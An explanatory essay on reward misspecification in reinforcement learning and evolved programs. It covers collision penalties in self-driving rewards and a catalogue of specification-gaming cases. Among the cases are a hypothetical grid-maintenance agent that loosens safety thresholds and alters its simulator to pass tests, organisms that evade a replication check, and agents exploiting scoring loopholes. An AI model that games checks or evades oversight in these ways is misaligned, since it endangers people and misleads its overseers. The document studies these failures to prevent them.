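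Enough deliveries can outweigh any finite penalty for a collision. If each delivery earns one point and each collision loses 1,000, then 1,001 extra deliveries outweigh one more collision. A designer who believes that no number of parcels justifies an injury can't express that belief with a sum of rewards and a finite penalty.

Hsu and colleagues replace the sum with a calculation based on the worst moment of a run. They give each state two numbers. One is positive while the robot is outside its target, and the other is positive while it is in a forbidden region. For each moment t, they take the larger of the target number at t and the highest forbidden-region number up to t. The run's score is the smallest of these values, and the agent tries to minimize it. The score can be zero or less only if the robot reaches the target without first entering the forbidden region. If the robot enters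 the forbidden region on the way, the score stays positive however well the run ends.

Where chance makes some risk unavoidable, a designer can instead require a minimum probability of reaching the target without a violation. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to keep costs low under such a requirement. With either method, somebody still has to specify the forbidden region and detect when the robot is in it.

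### Failures measured wrongly

A penalty applies only to failures that a sensor or test detects. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a robot rewarded for an office free of messes might cover them with material it can't see through, or hide when people are around so they can't tell it about new kinds of mess.

Poor detection lowers the average penalty for a failure. Suppose the delivery robot loses the correct 1,000 points for each collision its sensors register, but they register only one collision in 100. The average penalty per collision is then 10 points, which is below the break-even point of 16.7, so fast driving again scores higher. With two fixed policies, the sensors would need to register more than 1.67 percent of collisions for fast driving to score lower.

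Training can also change the detection rate. If the only bumper sensor is at the front, collisions in reverse go unpenalized, and a robot that reverses quickly through crowds may get more reward than one that drives forwards carefully. A sensor that worked well with an earlier policy may therefore miss most of the collisions that a later policy causes.

Marklund and colleagues describe a more serious case, also hypothetical. A utility company uses a highly capable coding agent to maintain the software that runs its power grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages result from protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and modifies the simulator so that the software still passes the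 tests. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The company included failure in its reward and also had a second check. But counting outages makes no distinction between a precautionary shutdown and the disaster it prevents. Since the shutdowns are far more common, the easiest way to lower the count is to remove the protection. Weighting each outage by its damage would not fix this quickly, because the weighted total would also fall when the small shutdowns stopped and would rise only after a blackout.

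### Failures that end the episode

Ending an episode when a robot falls over saves computing time, but it also cuts off all later rewards. If those rewards would have been negative overall, the agent gets a higher total reward by falling early.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, to encourage it to hurry, and gains 10 points for reaching the goal, which takes 20 steps. A successful run scores −20 + 10 = −10, while a run that crashes after 2 steps scores −2. Reaching the goal therefore scores higher than crashing only if the penalty for a crash is more than 8 points.

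The penalty needed to discourage crashing grows with the length of the route. If the goal is 40 steps away, a successful run returns −30, and the penalty has to exceed 28. A designer might choose a penalty of 15, test it on routes of 20 steps and find that the robot drives properly. But on any route longer than 27 steps, crashing at once would have a higher return than reaching the goal.

In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, dying never increased the agent's total reward over an episode. In the crash example, however, failing early is the best policy under the written reward, so further training would make the agent fail early more reliably.

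Ending an episode saves the agent points only because reinforcement learning usually counts every step afterwards as zero, which is better than −1. Alpern and Schneider model a stopped program as one that repeats its final state forever. If a crashed robot likewise kept losing 1 point per step until step 20, crashing would return −20 and be worse than finishing.

When the remaining rewards are positive, ending the episode works as a penalty, but its size depends on when the episode ends. Suppose the careful delivery robot works an eight-hour shift and a collision ends the shift early. A collision after the first hour forfeits 70 deliveries, whereas one six minutes before the end forfeits a single delivery. The implied penalty almost disappears by the end of the shift, although a pedestrian would be just as badly hurt.

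## Collision penalties in rewards for self-driving cars

Researchers who train simulated cars by reinforcement learning nearly always penalize collisions, but the penalty is often too small to make much difference. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers. They could estimate the return of a drive that ends in a crash for nine of the ten, and in the other, collisions seemed impossible.

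### Staying parked or crashing

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that everyone concerned would prefer the car to stay parked, yet seven of the nine reward functions give a higher return to the drive that ends in a crash.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Reach the destination |
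|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, combined with imitation learning | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving, with a hard-coded target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway driving with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
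| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

For the crowd task, the table uses −2,342, the value the reward formula gives. Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the car's speed at impact, but their final result for this task is consistent only with −2,342. Without the racing game, which shouldn't have to meet real-world safety standards, six of eight reward functions favour the crash.

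Only the racing game has no explicit penalty for failure. In most of the other failing cases, rewards for progress or speed far outweigh the penalty. With the imitation-learning reward, a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points ten times a second. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 100 points, which the car earns back in a sixth of a second. The original CARLA reward gives one point per metre and deducts 0.00002 of a point for the worst possible collision damage, so 0.02 millimetres of progress offsets the deduction.

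The motion-planner reward also deducts about 10 points for each second the car stands still, so a five-second wait loses about as many points as a collision.

Knox and colleagues add up these rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discount during training. Discounting wouldn't fix a reward function in which parking earns nothing and the reward for progress exceeds the crash penalty, because it shrinks a penalty late in the drive more than the rewards for earlier progress.

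The comparison is limited because it credits a crashed drive for the distance already covered, and a car that is halfway there keeps those points whatever it does next. With the imitation-learning reward, stopping for good at the halfway point would earn 18,000 points, more than the 16,900 for crashing there. The original CARLA reward fails even this milder test. It adds 0.05 points for each km/h the car gains and deducts the same for each km/h it loses. On Knox and colleagues' assumptions, stopping halfway earns 500 points and crashing there at 60 km/h earns 501.

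All nine reward functions rank a completed trip highest, so a car that could always arrive safely would gain nothing by crashing. The small penalty for a crash matters when a safe arrival is uncertain or impossible. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a road blocked by a stationary obstacle, where the car can eventually lose fewer points by hitting the obstacle than by waiting behind it.

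### How much risk a reward accepts

Two reward functions, for the intersection and the crowd, correctly rank parking above a certain crash. Knox and colleagues then asked how likely a crash could be before parking became the better choice. Suppose a car that sets off arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

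G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash).

Here G is the return of each drive. Rearranging the equation gives the number of successful trips per crash at the indifference point:

p/(1 − p) = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(idle)).

The car also covers half a trip before each crash, so the distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the trip length. This is the same kind of break-even calculation as for the delivery robot, but with staying parked as the alternative.

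Take a 1 km trip that returns 100 points if it succeeds, 0 if the car stays parked and −100 if it crashes. The equation becomes 0 = 100p − 100(1 − p), so p is 0.5. That means one successful trip per crash, or a collision every 1.5 km. Demanding safer driving requires a much lower value for the crash:

| Return of the crashed drive | Distance per collision at the indifference point |
|---|---|
| −100 | 1.5 km |
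| −1,000 | 10.5 km |
| −100,000 | about 1,000 km |
| −100 million | about 1 million km |

These returns include whatever the car earned before the crash. If the car earns the 100 points evenly along the route, it has 50 by halfway, so a crash there needs a penalty of 150 to bring the drive's total to −100.

Penalising the car for staying parked makes driving worthwhile at a higher collision rate. If the parked car in this example loses 50 points because time runs out, p falls to 0.25, and driving becomes worthwhile at one collision every 0.83 km.

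Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point of 0.11 km per collision for the intersection reward and 1.02 km for the crowd reward. They compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. To estimate the rate for a drunk driver aged 16 to 17, they multiplied the crash rate for that age group by 37, a published estimate of the added risk from alcohol. None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than that of the drunk teenager. The crowd reward is the strictest, and it still rewards driving more than parking at about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate.

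The human rates are only a rough guide to what society accepts. Knox and colleagues place the acceptable rate between those of drunk drivers and 16-year-olds, because 16-year-olds may drive but drunk driving is illegal. The collisions also aren't fully comparable, since the car in the crowd task averaged about 1.35 metres per second, roughly walking pace, and a simulator counts contacts that nobody would report to the police. These differences in severity and reporting could explain part of the 2,000-fold gap, but would leave much of it unexplained.

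The result also depends on the time limit. Knox and colleagues used 20 seconds for the intersection, so the parked car lost 1 point. With a limit of 60 seconds and everything else unchanged, it would lose 3 points, and the indifference point would drop from 110 metres per collision to about 50. The time limit may be chosen for practical training reasons, but it also changes how dangerous a drive can be before parking scores higher.

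### Would a heavy penalty stop the car from driving?

An untrained car crashes constantly. If the penalty for each crash is millions of points, the car may learn that the best policy is not to move, and never get enough practice to become safe. Low collision penalties could therefore be a deliberate compromise that lets the car gain experience.

Knox and colleagues reply that the right compromise changes as the car's driving improves. A penalty mild enough for a beginner will be too lenient once the car drives well, whereas the harm done by a collision doesn't depend on the driver's skill. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using explicit reward shaping. For example, the collision penalty could start low and rise to its true value during training. Because training would end with the true reward, the temporarily lower penalty would not change which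 policy is best.

This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not train a car this way and list a demonstration as future work. They do establish that a convenient penalty for early training shouldn't also serve as the definition of good driving.

They also suggest expressing everything in money, so that designers don't have to invent an exchange rate between collisions and kilometres. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, a figure used for small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 1 km trip is worth $2 to its passenger, one expected death offsets 5.8 million such trips. A penalty on that scale is close to what the table above requires for a million kilometres per collision, and far larger than the −10 or −100 in many published rewards.

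### Driving style and missing information

The two comparisons belong to a list of eight sanity checks. Another is to look for reward shaping that isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, and arguable cases in two more. The rewards encouraged cars to stay in the middle of the lane, steer straight, overtake or avoid changing lanes. These habits are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Of the ten publications studied closely, eight were among the 13, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward.

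Progress seems to be a true goal rather than a driving habit, but it can also be hard to reward correctly. Suppose one taxi always drops its passenger halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A reward proportional to distance scores them equally, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the taxi that cancels. In their comparison, a crashed car also keeps half the points for a journey its passenger never finished, because the reward is proportional.

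Designers can also check whether a reward leaves out an outcome people care about, such as passenger comfort, or counts one twice. For example, a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. To look for loopholes, a designer can take an undesirable drive, alter it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and see whether its return falls. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect the researchers had already noticed such behaviour and adjusted their rewards to stop it.

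The last check is whether a publication describes the whole problem. Only one of the ten papers fully reported its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and time step. Readers of the other nine couldn't have calculated the indifference point without writing to the authors.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car, watched what it did and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

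This process can remove a loophole that shows up in every run, but it is poorly suited to setting the penalty for rare crashes. Someone watching 500 km of simulated driving will usually see no difference between a policy that crashes once every 10,000 km and one that crashes once every million. A reward tuned this way may also work only with the learning algorithm and training time used during tuning.

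*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested that last concern in a small simulation called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A designer assigns one reward to each of the agent's four possible states, in which it is hungry, thirsty, both or neither.

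The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score that the agents achieved. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, and ranked the functions again. The rankings correlated at only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agents trained on one reward function averaged somewhere between 5,000 and 20,000 points over training with a discount factor of 0.99, but between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

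The researchers had excluded only the plainly wrong reward functions, so some of the disorder may come from others that did not describe the task properly. A smaller comparison avoids part of this problem by using 107 reward functions written by people, all of which encoded the task at least in easy layouts. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across four learning algorithms.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for this world in an hour. The participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average. Of their final choices, 83 percent made the intended behaviour optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward function gave the agent 0.5 points for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 point for being neither.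 When food and water were far apart, the agent earned the most reward by staying at the water and never eating.

The study also reports that 15 of 22 participants fitted their reward too closely to their own algorithm or settings. This figure is less persuasive because the researchers counted anyone who had tried and rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. A good choice for the participant's own algorithm could easily fail that test.

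In 83 percent of sessions, participants explained that they had ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Ranking situations without adding up their rewards could also produce the imitation-learning reward for driving. Its penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 100 points, which is more than the car earns for one step at 60 km/h (60 points) but less than it earns for two.

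Hungry Thirsty is a single toy problem, and participants had an hour, so the error rates may not apply to professional work on cars. But the task was also far simpler than driving, with four numbers to choose and a known true score to aim for.

### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

No later study appears to have repeated Knox and colleagues' calculation on a new set of published rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues came closest in 2024. They sorted driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and objected that a fixed collision penalty is the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They also called for a framework to validate rewards. Researchers have since proposed metrics that compare a reward with human preferences, such as the one in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025).

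Recent papers often state the right aim for a collision penalty. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls for one large enough to dominate every other objective. In *LearningFlow* (2025), language models propose and adjust the rewards during training, and one of them recommends a collision penalty substantial enough to discourage risky manoeuvres. Whether a particular penalty achieves either aim depends on all the other terms in the reward.

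*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision. A car that crashes and never arrives scores −0.75, below the 0 for staying parked, so this reward passes the parking test. Its indifference point is one collision per 1.25 trip lengths. However, episodes continue after a collision, so a car that hits something once and still arrives scores 0.25, more than it would by staying parked.

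Some rewards vary the collision penalty depending on what the car hits. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also deducts 15 for leaving the road and adds 25 for arriving. Ignoring the extra rewards for speed and progress, three successful trips offset five collisions with pedestrians. Safe reinforcement learning methods often limit risk separately from the reward, so these penalties may not be the only thing that discourages collisions.

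A larger collision penalty is not necessarily stricter, because its effect depends on the scale of the other reward terms. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a penalty such as −3,000, while *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) uses −500 and awards 200 points for reaching the goal. In *CaRL* (2025), the car earns the percentage of the route it completes, reduced for poor driving, and loses 1.0 for a collision. If the full route is worth 1, a car that crashes halfway scores −0.5 and would do better to stay parked. If the full route is worth 100, the same crash leaves it with 49, far more than it would get for parking.

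A different design stops progress from offsetting a crash, at least over short periods. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole chunk scores −5 regardless of the car's progress, and the training method adds no value for anything that might follow. Progress from earlier chunks still counts in the total for a drive.

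The indifference point doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen show this in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), where simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and a route has up to eight. The collision penalty varies at random between cars, so each car meets both careful and reckless drivers. Even at the most careful setting, a car that collides at 10 metres per second loses only 2 points, as many as it can earn from eight waypoints. Yet Gigaflow, an earlier system with similar reward terms, was reported to drive more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

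A small penalty can be enough when a car gives up almost nothing by avoiding a crash. Sisask and colleagues found evidence of this with the separate penalty for hitting the edge of the road. Cars with very low penalties hit the edge more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum made no difference. The researchers suspect this is because cars gain little from hitting the edge.

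A self-driving system that does well among copies of itself may not do as well in other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compared a reward for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying on the road with a more complex one that also covered comfort and lane position. Under either reward, cars rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but they did worse when a standard car-following formula controlled the other vehicles.

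The cars that Sisask and colleagues trained also found a way around a penalty for running red lights. Their simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the intersection, and deducts points when a car crosses the line on red. Some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, passed the end of the line and drove through without a penalty. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in the CARLA simulator and attributed about 16 percent to this trick. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way but ran very few red ones, so cars won't necessarily learn to exploit the gap in the rule. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the intersection on red, whichever lane the car uses.

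## Documented cases in games, robots and evolved programs

Researchers have reported tricks like the swerve around the traffic light since the 1990s, mostly from games, simulated robots and programs bred by artificial evolution. The cases are easiest to compare by the criterion the designer left out. Some scores kept rising without any progress towards the goal. Some tasks had unwritten limits on how to reach the goal. In other cases the designers had a rule against failure but removed it or measured failure badly.

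### Points without progress

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge consists of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit in an army. The designers wanted the agents to defeat the enemy quickly, and they rewarded damage to enemy units' hit points and shields. Units of the Protoss race regain their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped design the challenge, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill Protoss units, and instead let their shields recover and then damaged them again.

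Suppose an enemy unit has 50 shield points and 50 hit points, and each point of damage earns 1 point of reward. Killing the unit straight away earns 100. An agent that strips the shield ten times, letting it refill each time, and then kills the unit earns 600. Subtracting a point for every shield point the enemy regains would fix this, because a round of damage and recovery would then earn nothing. Samvelyan's team patched the loophole, but Dharna and colleagues do not describe how.

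The NetHack Challenge agents that stayed on the early levels were scored in a similar way, since each monster they killed earned points whether or not they went deeper. Martin Klissarov and colleagues later trained NetHack agents on a more specific goal, finding a character called the Oracle somewhere on levels 4 to 9. Their agent succeeded 40 percent of the time on a task where earlier methods had often failed. The recorded games showed that it spent all its time on the first level, where it hunted, killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate. While the player hallucinates, every monster on the screen changes appearance at each step, and often one of them eventually looked like the Oracle. The test for success checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, not which character was really there.

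In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move over land and scored them by their average speed during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like bodies but, according to Lehman and colleagues, got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to travel further. A creature can only fall once, so a much longer trial would have lowered its average speed. Sims instead let each creature settle before he started measuring, which removed the benefit of starting out tall.

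A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game Q\*bert for points. The algorithm found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without the game going on to the second. The platforms blinked and the score kept climbing while the player wandered about. This bug raised the record for such systems from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the new algorithm played about 40 times better.

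### Limits on the means that nobody wrote down

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls, blocks and ramps. They rewarded one team for staying hidden and the other for finding it, and gave the hiders a head start. In early versions, the playground had no edge. The hiders picked up a wall and kept running away, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. People who play hide-and-seek usually assume that the hiders will stay nearby.

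The researchers enclosed the space with walls and added a penalty that depended on how far an agent went outside it. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case the agents got through the walls. Such a backup would have been sensible, because the hiders later learned to push ramps out through a corner of the enclosure so the seekers couldn't use them. The seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

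In a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games because it often opened with a move an enormous distance away. Its opponents expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A limit on the distance between moves would have prevented this. Cancelling any match in which a program crashed would have been a worse fix, since a losing program could then have avoided defeat by crashing.

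Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the StarCraft challenge, recalled an experiment in which the agents learned to run out of bounds. When they did, the game's built-in program took over their units and fought quite competently. The experiment had no shaping rewards, so the agents earned nothing for repeatedly damaging shields, but they were rewarded for winning even if they did not do the fighting themselves. The rewards rose, and the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight. The researchers later changed the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over.

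Simulated physics offers many unintended means, because a programmer who writes a simulator tests it on ordinary movements. Lehman and colleagues collected these examples:

| Task | Flaw in the software | What evolved | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming (Sims) | Errors in the motion calculation grew at high speed | Creatures twitched small body parts and shot through the water | Sims patched the simulator |
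| Jumping (Sims) | An error in the handling of collisions | Creatures knocked two of their own corners together and flew into the air | Sims patched the simulator |
| Crawling, with soft bodies | Smaller bodies got a coarser simulation | Tiny creatures sank into the ground and drifted along on the force that pushed them out | A minimum size, more damping and smaller errors at the ground |
| Getting past walls in the video game NERO | A little-known bug in the game engine | Robots wiggled their way up vertical walls | The developers fixed the bug |

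Some limits are missing from a specification because an expert would never think to mention them. An evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system that met the formal requirements and performed twice as well as two designs that an earlier study had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another case, William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model to forbid this. The next search produced a result that broke another law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

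The problem also occurs in real hardware. Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second, and withheld the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the rhythm. They rewarded any measurable signal, a frequency close to the target and a steady rhythm. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The score did not require the circuit to generate its own signal. The evaluation also sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, enough time for 50 oscillations at the target frequency, so a signal that was briefly steady could score well.

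### A failure rule removed on purpose

Sumeet Batra and colleagues deliberately dropped the rule that ends a run when a simulated humanoid's torso gets too low. Their algorithm searched for many different ways of moving and sorted them by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. Without the rule, the humanoid fell over and travelled on its hips, which brought the value for both feet close to zero. A value of zero for both had seemed impossible, since a walker has to step on something.

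The torso rule, which ends the run when the robot falls, saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, if a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the ground, the penalties for wasted energy count against the earlier good steps. A designer who sees such a rule as a training convenience may remove it without noticing that it also defined the task.

This case is closer to a controlled comparison than most anecdotes, because the researchers changed one condition and saw what became possible. But it is a doubtful example of reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues explain that the algorithm rewards behaviour it has not produced before, so the researchers partly wanted an unfamiliar way of moving. Antoine Cully and colleagues got a similar surprise in 2015 from a simulated six-legged robot. They asked for the fastest gait at every combination of foot contact, and when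 no feet were allowed to touch the ground, the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

### Failures that the score missed

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. A good controller had to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

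The controllers applied forces too large for the simulator to store, so the recorded value rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no stress, and the landing earned a perfect score. Feldt's score did include the failure criterion, and it would have heavily penalised a force slightly below the storage limit. The measurement failed only for the most violent landings, which in reality could have killed the pilot. Comparing the recorded force with the aircraft's deceleration would have exposed the error, because an aircraft can't brake with no force acting on it.

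The Q\*bert player from Freiburg also benefited from a failure that the game didn't penalize. It lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and collected the points for killing it. For some reason the game did not deduct a life, so the player could repeat this until the run reached its limit of 100,000 frames.

A program can also avoid a recorded failure by doing nothing. In one project with GenProg, the program-repair tool that produced the empty list, researchers limited each candidate program's processor time to stop runaway computations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. Tom Murphy's game-playing program of 2013 paused Tetris just before it would have lost, and left it paused. Both behaviours satisfy a safety property, since the sleeping program never exceeds its allowance and the paused game never ends in defeat. To exclude them, a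 designer also needs a liveness property, such as one requiring the program to finish or the game to continue.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so the test did not detect how fast they replicated elsewhere.

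Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal inputs. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by continuously tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

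In the Atari game Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying than by advancing to the next level. The player runs from the Coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. If the player dies at the right moment, the game repeats part of Level 1, where a trained agent earns more than it does on the unfamiliar Level 2. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) credit earlier researchers with discovering this trick, declare every death on Level 1 unacceptable, and try two ways of preventing these deaths.

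One attempted fix was to make the penalty for dying larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. Deaths became much rarer, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero. Saunders and colleagues investigated the same pattern in Pong, where they had declared the bottom of the screen off limits, and found that the agent kept forgetting to avoid it. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The penalty was large enough, but once the agent stopped making forbidden moves, it no longer received the penalties that had taught it to avoid them.

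The other method blocked fatal moves before they happened. A person did this for the first four and a half hours of play, and then a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. The classifier stopped the agent's usual trick. After 16 million frames, however, the agent began to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The classifier failed to block this, presumably because the corner looked unlike its training examples, and deaths became almost as common as without blocking. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the classifier. The agent then died about once in 10,000 frames, compared with once in 200 without oversight.

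### What lists of anecdotes can establish

Some well-known cases never happened. In 2023, news outlets reported that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulated test because the operator was stopping it from destroying targets. The colonel who had told the story at a conference then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. The story was probably easier to believe because it resembled a real case, in that the drone earned points for destroying targets and no criterion protected the operator.

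The published collections are much better evidence that an event took place. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, presents 26 anecdotes. Sixteen are newly recorded accounts from the scientists involved, and ten come from public interviews, posts and papers. First-hand accounts are valuable because details change in retelling. The DeepMind post and the original paper on the Lego block, for example, differ on which reward the flip earned. Not all 26 anecdotes are failures, since twelve appear under reward hacking, six under language models and similar systems, and eight concern superhuman play and scientific discovery.

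None of these collections can show how common the failures are, because nobody counted the experiments they came from. Dharna and colleagues asked other researchers for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and directly approached people from whom they expected a good story. Nobody would have replied with an experiment in which the reward worked as intended. Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna and colleagues had about 60 examples in April 2020, taken from existing lists and contributed by other researchers. If those 60 came from 600 experiments, the failure rate would be 10 percent, and if they came from 60,000, it would be 0.1 percent.

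The lists also overlap, so adding up their entries would count some cases two or three times. CoastRunners, for example, appears in OpenAI's post, in Krakovna and colleagues' post and in *AI Finds A Way*. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to write both collections of anecdotes, and Victoria Krakovna is an author of the newer one.

Ordinary research papers have the opposite bias. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, and treat earlier failures as bugs to fix. A survey of published results would therefore miss most of the failures. Based on their own experience, Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the intended and the actual goal is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. This informed opinion concerns the causes of surprises and doesn't establish how many experiments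 produce one.

A selected list can still support claims that need only a few examples. Dharna and colleagues argue that reward hacking isn't limited to one kind of algorithm, because evolution and reinforcement learning have both produced robots that move without using their feet and creatures that travel by falling over. This argument needs only one sound case for each kind of algorithm. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often such surprises occur, though the answers would still depend on what people noticed and remembered.

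## Why an optimiser finds what the specification left out

A missing criterion doesn't cause trouble on its own. Plenty of specifications omit something and still produce systems that do what their designers wanted. The argument that an optimiser will find the gap needs four premises:

1. The specification lacks a criterion that the designer cares about.
2. Some behaviour violates that criterion and scores at least as well as the intended behaviour.
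3. The search reaches that behaviour.
4. Nothing else holds the system back from it.

The boat in CoastRunners circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the race because four conditions held: the score didn't require finishing, circling earned more than racing, the agent came across circling during training, and it had no earlier habit of racing to hold it back.

If a violation scores "at least as well" as the intended behaviour, it either scores higher, in which case more training favours it, or ties, in which case the result depends on which behaviour is easier to reach. The argument's conclusion is only that the violation will happen. How much harm it causes depends on which criterion is missing.

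### Specifications that leave nothing out

The argument fails if the specification is complete. The rules of Go come close, since they define exactly who has won. Few tasks outside games have such rules, and Marklund and colleagues, in their paper on consequentialist objectives, tried to calculate how much a designer would have to specify without them. They assume that the proxy scores only outcomes and that the agent is capable enough to find the best policy under it, and they prove a minimum for the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward to keep performance above a chosen safety threshold.

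In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only some outcomes turn out to be attainable. Suppose 1 outcome in 100 is safe, 1 in a million is attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The minimum is then

1,000,000 × 2.3 bits = 2.3 million bits,

where 2.3 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a probability of 0.5 and one of 0.01, a measure of how far apart they are. The designer needs the factor of a million because most safe outcomes on any list will prove unattainable, so the list has to be long.

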